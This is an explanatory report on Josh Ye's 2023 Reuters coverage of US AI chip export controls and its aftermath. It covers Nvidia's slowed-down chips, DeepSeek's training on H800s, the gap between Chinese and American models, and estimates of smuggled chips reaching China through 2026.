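# Josh Ye's reporting on US chip export controls and China's AI industry

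## Who is Josh Ye, and which US rules did the reporting follow?

Josh Ye is a former technology journalist who covered China's internet and games companies from Hong Kong, first for the South China Morning Post and later for Reuters. In 2023 Ye wrote or co-wrote a series of Reuters stories on US export controls on AI chips, the processors developers use to build and run AI models. Export controls ban the sale of certain goods to a country or require a government licence for it. Chinese developers bought most of their AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Tech Wire Asia (2024) put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the bans at 90%.

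Washington began to cut off that supply in September 2022, and Ye reported on how Chinese companies responded. Many bought slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. Some found banned chips through dealers in Shenzhen. The internet company Tencent drew on a stockpile, and its rival Baidu ordered from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that had started making its own AI chips.

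### From games to AI chips

Ye covered video games before chips. In a 2024 interview with the games-industry podcast Naavik, Ye recalled starting out on a student newspaper at the University of Pittsburgh, where friends in the dormitory bonded over the game League of Legends. Few people knew that Tencent owned the game's maker, and Ye thought the story had received too little coverage. Ye then became a business reporter at the South China Morning Post and came to focus on technology, mainly games, entertainment and social media. *Tencent & China's Gaming Crackdown with Josh Ye*, an episode of the podcast Analyse Asia from those years, covers Beijing's restrictions on the games industry and Tencent's likely turn to foreign markets.

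Ye moved to Reuters around 2022 and, according to the account given to Naavik, became its main reporter on the software and internet industry. Ye still often covered games. One fairly typical story, *China's Tencent takes over two ByteDance video game teams*, relied on a single anonymous source for the news and on a company database to show that a Tencent investment firm wholly owned the new studio.

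Ye was an internet reporter rather than a semiconductor specialist, so the chip stories are strongest on what buyers were doing and rely on analysts and consultants for the engineering. The beat was still useful for covering the export controls, because Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which an internet reporter in Hong Kong would be calling anyway, were also buying Nvidia's chips in bulk.

At the time of the Naavik interview, Ye was leaving Reuters to become head of international communications at VSPO, an esports (organised video game competition) company. A Telum Media interview, *Telum Talks To*, apparently from 2025, lists Ye as Head of Communications at Hero Esports.

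### The chip stories of 2023

Five stories matter most here, along with a shorter factbox that Ye wrote in November:

- On 3 May, Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) looked at the H800, a slowed-down Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Stephen Nellis and Jane Lee reported from San Francisco and Ye from Hong Kong.
- On 20 June, Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023), in *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, described dealers who could supply small numbers of banned chips.
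- On 22 September, The Japan Times (2023) ran a Reuters story in which investors predicted a shakeout among the many Chinese companies building large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots.
- On 20 October, Ye (2023), in *US chip curbs give Huawei a chance to fill the Nvidia void*, reported analysts' views on whether Huawei could take over Nvidia's customers.
- On 7 November, Ye (2023), in *Factbox-How Huawei plans to rival Nvidia in the AI chip business*, set out what was publicly known about Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910B.
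- On 15 November, Tencent's president told analysts how long the company's Nvidia chips would last, and Ye (2023), in *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic*, reported it.

Ye probably contributed to the September story, but his role is the least certain of any on the list because the version in BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, credits Reuters and names no reporter. The story is included because investors and analysts cited chip shortages as one reason they expected weaker models to disappear.

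The Tencent story is the last chip story known to carry Ye's name. Reuters returned to the subject that December with *After US curbs, Tencent and small chip designers chase Nvidia's China crown*, by Mo and Potkin (2023).

### How a wire story works

Reuters is a wire service, so other outlets buy its stories and reprint them, often with changes. A Bangladeshi newspaper ran the May story a day later, credited to Reuters but with a Beijing dateline, although the three reporters were in San Francisco and Hong Kong. A trade site gave the June story a new headline, *Inside China's high-end Nvidia AI chip black market*. "Black market" is a little stronger than the reporters' own phrase, "de facto underground market", and they noted that buying and selling the chips is legal in China.

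Reprints can also make one piece of reporting look like several. Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023) came out the day after the May story, repeats that story's findings with credit to Reuters, and adds no new evidence.

A line at the end of a Reuters story usually names the reporters and editors but doesn't show who found what, so people outside Reuters can't tell which facts in the May and June stories came from Ye. The two Huawei stories and the Tencent story carry only Ye's name.

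Most of the judgements in these stories come from people Reuters interviewed. Some are named analysts and executives. Others are anonymous, and Reuters usually gives the reason. The dealers in the June story, for instance, would not give their names because their imports broke US rules. Reporters also ask the companies and governments concerned for comment and print any reply. But Reuters opened the May story with its own judgement, calling the effects of the controls on China's technology sector "only minimal". Seven weeks later, Ye and colleagues printed a US Commerce Department statement that the controls had had a "substantial impact" on China's supply of high-end chips, and did not reconcile the two assessments.

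The May, June and October stories also all quote Charlie Chai, a Shanghai-based analyst at the research firm 86Research. Each time, Chai said that the controls were manageable for China or that Washington was unlikely to press hard for the moment. Chai may well have been right, but the repeated quotes are one analyst's opinion rather than independent support for it.

### GPUs, training and inference

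The chips at issue are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first developed them to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations that can run at the same time. Running an AI model involves the same kind of work. A model is in practice a very large collection of numbers, and producing an answer means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor.

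A large language model (LLM) is a model of this sort trained on large amounts of text. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the model's numbers slightly. This repeats until the predictions are good. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

Training and inference place different demands on hardware, which is why the distinction matters for export controls. The biggest models do not fit on one chip, so developers train them across many, often thousands, that must constantly exchange results. Answering a user's question with a finished model demands far less of the hardware, so a company short of good chips can save them for training and run inference on weaker ones. Tencent said in November 2023 that it would try to do this.

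### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 the Biden administration ordered Nvidia to stop exporting its two most advanced AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100, to mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia said it could lose $400 million in sales in one quarter if Chinese customers turned down the alternatives it offered.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued broader rules. According to Reuters, they capped a chip's ability to calculate with extremely precise numbers, which matters for the supercomputers used in military research and much less for language models. They also capped the speed at which chips pass data to one another, which AI training depends on. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, slower versions of the two banned chips, and sold them legally in China.

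This was partly deliberate. According to Reuters, part of the US strategy was to avoid a shock so severe that Chinese companies would abandon American chips and put everything into developing their own. An anonymous chip industry executive, who had discussed the rules privately with regulators, said the government wanted to avoid immediate disruption while still wearing down China's capability over time. A fixed cap can do this because the chips sold elsewhere keep improving. Nvidia said the rules required it to make products with "an expanding gap between the two markets".

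The May and June stories belong to this period, when a Chinese company could still buy an H800 openly. BIS ended that in October 2023. Rhodium Group, a research firm, noted that the bureau had recognised the flaws in its original thresholds and substantially reworked them within a year. The new thresholds were based on a chip's raw computing power, both in total and relative to its physical size. Neither measures how fast chips exchange data, so slowing down the connections no longer made a chip legal to export. The change put the A800 and H800 off limits and cut short the plans of Nvidia's American competitor AMD, which had been considering Chinese versions of its own GPUs. Ye's Huawei and Tencent stories come from the weeks after this change, when Tencent could no longer order H800s and had to ration the ones it had.

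Nvidia tried again with the H20, a weaker chip that it designed to fit the 2023 rules. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed course that July.

Washington then went much further. Reuters (2025) reported on 9 December 2025 that the US would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 but has more memory. Washington was now willing to license a better chip than the ones it had banned in 2022. The decision did not cover Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Lee and Li, in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, had described Blackwell's B200 as officially restricted in mid-2025.

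The US licensed large numbers of AI chips for sale to China, but few were shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on records that a House committee released in November 2026. They cover Nvidia and AMD licences from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong. American reluctance does not seem to have been the cause. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China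 under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was admitting the chips only case by case.

The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. Reuters, citing a Financial Times report that it could not immediately verify, said that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 H200s, of the up to 100,000 that the US had cleared for each company. Nvidia's sales suggest a larger trade, since it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. For 20,000 chips, that would be $120,000 each, which is implausibly high for the chips alone, so other buyers, later deliveries or complete servers probably account for much of the total.

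Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the $2.4 billion figure on an earnings call on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, even though Washington was prepared to license them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that Nvidia also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

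## Did Nvidia's slowed-down chips hold back model training in China?

Slower chips did not stop Chinese companies from training strong models. The clearest evidence came in December 2024, when DeepSeek published a model it said it had trained on H800s, one of the slowed-down chips Nvidia made for China. Getting enough chips has been the harder problem. Reuters' story of 3 May 2023 was largely right about the effect of slower chips, but its reporters wrote little about supply because Chinese companies could still order H800s from Nvidia at the time.

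### Precision and speed

The 2022 cap on high-precision calculation did little to hold back language models. Computers can store numbers with more digits by using more bits. Many scientific and military simulations need those extra digits because rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Language models mostly don't, since rough values are good enough. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes doing much of the training with 8-bit numbers, while the H800's precision handicap applies to 64-bit ones. Chip industry sources told Reuters that the cap was effective against supercomputers, its intended target.

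The cap on chip-to-chip speed mattered because a chip that has finished its share of a training step often has to wait for results from the others. Nvidia had not published the H800's performance, but Reuters saw a specification sheet that listed its chip-to-chip speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's peak of 900.

### What a slower link costs

A link less than half as fast does not double the training time, because chips spend much of their time calculating and the H800 does the relevant calculations about as fast as the H100. As an illustration, suppose that on H100s a share f of the training time goes on waiting for data from other chips. On H800s the waiting takes 900/400, or 2.25, times as long, and the rest takes the same time as before. The total is then:

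(1 − f) + 2.25f = 1 + 1.25f

Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a startup that helped AI models run better on limited hardware, estimated that the whole system would run 10% to 30% slower. In this simple model, that means H100s would spend 8% to 24% of their time waiting. The H800 would take twice as long only if H100s spent 80% of their time waiting, which would mean the system was badly designed whichever chip it used.

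An anonymous industry source told Reuters that in that worse case, a company would spend $20 million on a training run instead of $10 million. The source thought this would be unpleasant but would not stop Alibaba or Baidu.

The formula probably overstates the penalty for a skilled team, because it counts chips as idle while data travels, and good software can give them other calculations to do in the meantime. Rao expected this sort of fix, telling Reuters, "There are ways to get around all this algorithmically." He did not expect the speed cap to become a barrier for about ten years.

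### What the reporters had to go on

These were predictions made before Nvidia had shipped the H800 in high volumes, and Reuters cited no test of the chip against an H100. Rao knew the problem well, but he ran a company that sold ways to work around limited hardware, so he had a commercial reason for optimism.

The figure that looks most like a test result is Tencent's estimate that H800 systems would cut the training time for its largest model from 11 days to four. Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* reports that Tencent had trained a trillion-parameter model in October 2022 (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model), had already cut the time from 50 days to 11 on the same data, and projected four days for the new H800 cluster. Yicai Global's *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* also compares the cluster with Tencent's previous generation. Neither account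 mentions the H100.

Reuters used the figure fairly, as evidence that even a slowed chip was an improvement for Chinese firms. But the figure can't show that the controls had little effect, though a reader could easily think it does. Tencent might have cut the training time further with H100s.

Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software startup Anyscale, gave a different reason not to worry about the restriction. He said it would have had "a lot more impact" if the industry still expected models to keep getting bigger, as it had two years earlier. This argument has held up less well. DeepSeek's second model had 236 billion parameters and its third had 671 billion. Daniel was right that developers would look for cheaper designs, but they used the savings to build larger models.

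Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, expected the gap between Chinese and American hardware to "grow quickly over time", because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. Nvidia had an interest in Washington believing this, since a fixed cap that became more restrictive as requirements grew would not need replacing. But his reasoning was sound. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the network cards in their H800 servers limited DeepSeek's model to 67 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for a user. On Nvidia's later GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and concern inference, not training, but they show how quickly a fixed speed limit could have seriously held back Chinese developers.

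Nobody could observe that with the H800, because the US barred its export to China in October 2023. Its legal replacement, the H20, was much weaker. Tom's Hardware put the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the speed of the H20 in the number formats used for AI.

### DeepSeek's training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran together. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

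DeepSeek said plainly that the dollar figure left out earlier research and trial runs, but the figure became famous and people often took it for the cost of developing the model. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, made the same objection in *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to the House science committee (Allen, 2025), saying that hundreds of experiments came before the successful run. He also said that the figure excluded post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's answers. DeepSeek's cost table does include 5,000 GPU hours for that stage, though apparently not the cost of training another DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train this one.

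The reported GPU hours look believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula for training costs and got about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported number. For comparison, Meta used 30.84 million hours on faster H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as no better than DeepSeek's.

Most of that elevenfold difference seems to come from the model's design. DeepSeek divided the model into many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. By Zhao and colleagues' count, training DeepSeek's model takes about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama.

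The engineers also worked around the slow links directly:

- They avoided splitting individual calculations across chips during training, a common technique that requires a lot of traffic over the links Nvidia had slowed.
- They arranged the work so that chips could calculate on one batch of data while another batch was in transit.
- They fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

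Rao had predicted this. In the illustration above, DeepSeek pushed f towards zero. To do so, it had to devote up to 20 of each chip's internal processor units to moving data, leaving fewer for computation. According to the House China Select Committee (2026), company records show that Nvidia staff also helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency.

Allen saw DeepSeek's design as strong evidence that the company used H800s, as it said, because much of the engineering makes most sense for a team with slow links between chips. Some people suspect that DeepSeek secretly used banned H100s, and Allen reported claims that it owned some. Other Chinese developers used H800s too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 for training Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and 512 for MiniMax-M1.

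DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues wrote in the DeepSeek paper that "policy and regulatory constraints" had held the company to just over two thousand. Clever engineering can make up for a slow link, but making up for 14,000 missing chips is much harder. DeepSeek's chief executive had said in an interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

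### A year of legal sales

Chinese companies had about a year to buy the slowed-down chips, and they bought heavily. Allen told the committee that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023. That total covers everything Nvidia sold there, and nobody outside the company has precise figures for the A800 and H800.

Reuters' sources said officials in Washington had wanted to avoid an immediate shock, while government sources told Allen that officials had expected Chinese buyers to be stuck with the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design something new for China. Nvidia instead took finished A100s and blew fuses on them to slow their connections. Former officials said it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that the slowed-down chips would defeat the purpose of the rules.

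Both accounts may be partly true, since officials can want different things from the same rule. But if Allen's sources are right, the "minimal" effects Reuters reported in May resulted from a mistake that Washington had already noticed but didn't correct until October.

### The shakeout that investors expected

The mood had changed by September 2023, when investors complained in a Reuters story, reprinted by BusinessWorld, that Chinese LLMs were too similar and that few had a way to make money. The story cited figures from the brokerage CLSA showing that China had at least 130 LLMs, or 40% of the world's total, compared with 50% for the US. It also said that difficulties in getting Nvidia's chips were starting to "bite".

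Esme Pau, an analyst at the bank Macquarie, forecast that weaker models would gradually disappear over the next six to 12 months because of chip restrictions, high costs and competition. She also expected a price war. Yuan Hongwei, chair of the venture capital firm Z&Y Capital, thought that only two or three general-purpose models would dominate the market.

The expected price war came in May 2024, when Alibaba and Baidu, among others, sharply cut the prices developers paid to use their models. There was also a chip shortage. In *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, Lim (2024) relayed reporting from The Information that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were asking heavy corporate users to wait in line. The video platform Kuaishou, which had trained its video generator on chips such as the A800, limited the number of people who could test it.

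Pau's forecast about weaker models is hard to check because there seems to be no later count comparable to CLSA's, though many of the 130 probably did fade away. Yuan's prediction looks wrong so far. When the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw a growing number of Chinese companies working at the country's frontier. A year later, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) described "a rotating cast of dozens". The September story did not mention DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu AI, which became three of the strongest developers.

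Low prices did not last. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that developers and cloud companies were restricting access and raising prices because demand had exceeded the supply of chips. According to Caixin's summary, Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January and then raised prices. Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package.

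Much of the new demand came from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot. Export controls were only one cause of the shortage, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could not make enough advanced chips to meet global demand. By 2026, many Chinese companies were struggling to get enough chips to serve the people who wanted to use their models, a problem that the May 2023 Reuters story about training had barely considered.

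### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this number is normally the time since American models first performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. It isn't a forecast of how long China will take to reach today's American level.

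CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The agency estimated each model's ability from the test questions it got right, weighting five subject areas equally. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

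The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics contest, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can't tune a model for a test they have never seen, so the private result probably deserves more weight. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure with its own index. Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

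Other measures made the race look closer in the middle of 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages can't be converted into months, because once the leading models answer nearly everything on a test correctly, half a year of progress may add only a point or two.

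The UK's AI Security Institute also found that the gap had narrowed. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the institute had found the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to be four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to 10 months for open models, which anyone can download.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of export controls. CyberScoop reported that Allen asked the House committee where China's industry might be if US policy had been different, and no benchmark can answer that. American companies also have more money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and some of that difference would exist without export controls. But Feith (2026) noted in testimony to the Senate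 banking committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had themselves named access to advanced chips as their main constraint.

The gap may now be growing again. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year. An analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blamed the chip controls. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Chips may be only part of the reason. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) described a simultaneous effort by Washington and American AI companies to cut off smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

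## How did banned Nvidia chips reach Chinese buyers, and in what numbers?

In June 2023, Chinese buyers could get banned Nvidia chips from small dealers, usually a few at a time. By 2025, dealers were selling whole servers by the hundred. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of that year. Chinese companies also rented banned chips in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026.

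### The dealers of Huaqiangbei

Ye, Kirton and Lin's story of 20 June 2023 starts in Huaqiangbei, an electronics district of Shenzhen, where small shops selling things like camera parts and drones fill the lower floors of the SEG Plaza skyscraper. Nobody advertised AI chips there, but two vendors told Reuters in person that they could supply small numbers of A100s for $20,000 each, double the usual price. Kirton probably made the visit, having reported from Shenzhen and photographed the market on 8 June.

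Ye and colleagues spoke to 10 vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China, who said small numbers of A100s were easy to get. Only one could supply the newer H100. An electronics procurement website listed about 40 sellers of A100s, and the reporters found more listings on the shopping site Taobao and on two social media apps.

Dealers have a reason to exaggerate what they can get, and some warned that refurbished chips were often passed off as A100s. Reuters did not say it had bought or tested any of the chips. But two named buyers in Hong Kong support the dealers' account. Ivan Lau, co-founder of the startup Pantheon Lab, was negotiating for two to four A100s at about $19,150 each, with no warranty. Vinci Chow, an economics lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, said his department had bought four from local vendors for research.

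According to the vendors, most customers were app developers, startups, researchers or gamers, and one vendor also sold to local governments. Some of the chips were surplus stock that reached the market after Nvidia shipped large quantities to big American companies. Dealers imported others through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore.

The sales were legal in China, but the imports broke US rules. Nvidia told Reuters it did not allow exports of the A100 or H100 to China and would take "immediate and appropriate action" if it learned that a customer was breaking the law. The Commerce Department said reports of illicit buying were "not a surprise" and that it investigated alleged violations.

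### How small was the trade in 2023?

Reuters could not estimate how many banned chips were entering China or how much of the demand they met. But the figures in its story show that these dealers were far from supplying a large AI developer. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s. At $20,000 each, 30,000 chips would cost $600 million and take 7,500 purchases the size of Chow's.

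TrendForce's figure looks too high in hindsight, since DeepSeek needed only about 2,000 H800s for a much stronger model. But even 2,000 chips would have been far more than these vendors described.

The big companies had little reason to use them while they could still order H800s from Nvidia. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also judged that smuggling was fairly limited, though it expected larger operations to follow. Ye and colleagues therefore seem to have described the market accurately as it was then.

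### From single cards to whole servers

The trade grew after the October 2023 ban on the H800 gave larger buyers a reason to look for smuggled chips. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia products. Semafor's summary of the investigation, *China's underground AI chip market* (2024), says some offered servers with eight high-end chips for about $300,000. The Journal also found a student who had carried six chips through Singapore customs for $600. According to Semafor, the quantities were still too small for a tech giant but could meet the needs of a startup or a small research institute.

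The New York Times found larger orders a month later. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000, about as many as DeepSeek used.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of high-end Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. According to Lee and Li's account of its findings, a rack of eight B200s sold for $420,000 to $490,000, and a distributor called Gate of the Era had sales of nearly $400 million. If all those sales were B200 racks, the distributor sold about 7,000 chips. Vendors were promoting the B200 on social media and offering testing and after-sales support, which Lau's dealers had refused to provide in 2023.

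The B200 racks cost about 50% more than the standard price, while A100s had cost double the standard price in 2023. Charlie Chai of 86Research told Reuters that year that the premium could collapse as AI startups left the market. If the two chips are a fair comparison, the premium did shrink, but demand was clearly not disappearing, so a larger supply seems a better explanation.

### Estimating the total

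Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate. It counts chips by how many H100s would provide the same computing power, and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An A100 counts for a little under a third of an H100, so TrendForce's 30,000 A100s would be about 9,500 H100-equivalents, roughly a thirtieth of the low end of Epoch's range.

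Epoch made the estimate in two ways and then blended them:

- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or had gone missing, reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave about 530,000.
- It multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. This gave about 700,000.

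Both methods depend heavily on guesses. For the first, Epoch assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 100,000 chips, the true total would be 1 million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%. For the second, the assumed sales per vendor ranged from 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

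Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of documented cases. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, and the other involves chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the Megaspeed figure is based on that gap. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

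CNAS researchers had earlier estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are broadly consistent with Epoch's, but the three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch based much of its second method on the CNAS model. Some of the underlying data is also weak. CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

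Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two countries' figures could differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large would be expected if smugglers were hiding their servers' destination from Malaysian customs.

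The small-scale trade that Ye and colleagues found has continued alongside the large-scale trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so its totals are almost certainly too low.

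### What prosecutors have alleged

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. That is more than four times the cost of TrendForce's 30,000 A100s at Shenzhen prices. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the month of the H800 ban.

One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

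By Epoch's reading, the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of chips as having reached China, in shipments made in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege, however, that most of the servers the defendants ordered through a front company went there. In a smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

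Federal authorities have since arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that the company's most advanced chips were being diverted to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Senators were looking into Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and Huang's personal relationship with one of its former executives.

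Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres and cloud companies. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Jensen Huang's answers about Megaspeed leave some doubt about what Nvidia knew. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. But according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he also told senators he first became aware in 2025 that it might be doing so. These statements are hard to reconcile unless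 the investigation alone didn't make Huang suspect Megaspeed.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still boxed. When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang over Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion, he replied, "It was not a lie", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

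Huang did not say how many chips were involved. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that number the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish. McGuire added that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025.

### Renting chips abroad

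A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China by renting it in a foreign data centre, sending over its data and downloading the trained model. US rules generally permitted this, with restrictions on certain users and purposes. Epoch leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. Overseas training had reportedly increased steadily since Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip that April. DeepSeek was an exception, training its model in China. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately verify it (Tanna, 2025, *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*).

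Internal Megaspeed records list US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the US does not allow China to import freely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story whose headline is in Singapore dollars. They include a US$1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems under an agreement to supply computing power to Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. At about US$3.5 million each, these systems were probably much larger than the eight-chip racks on sale in China.

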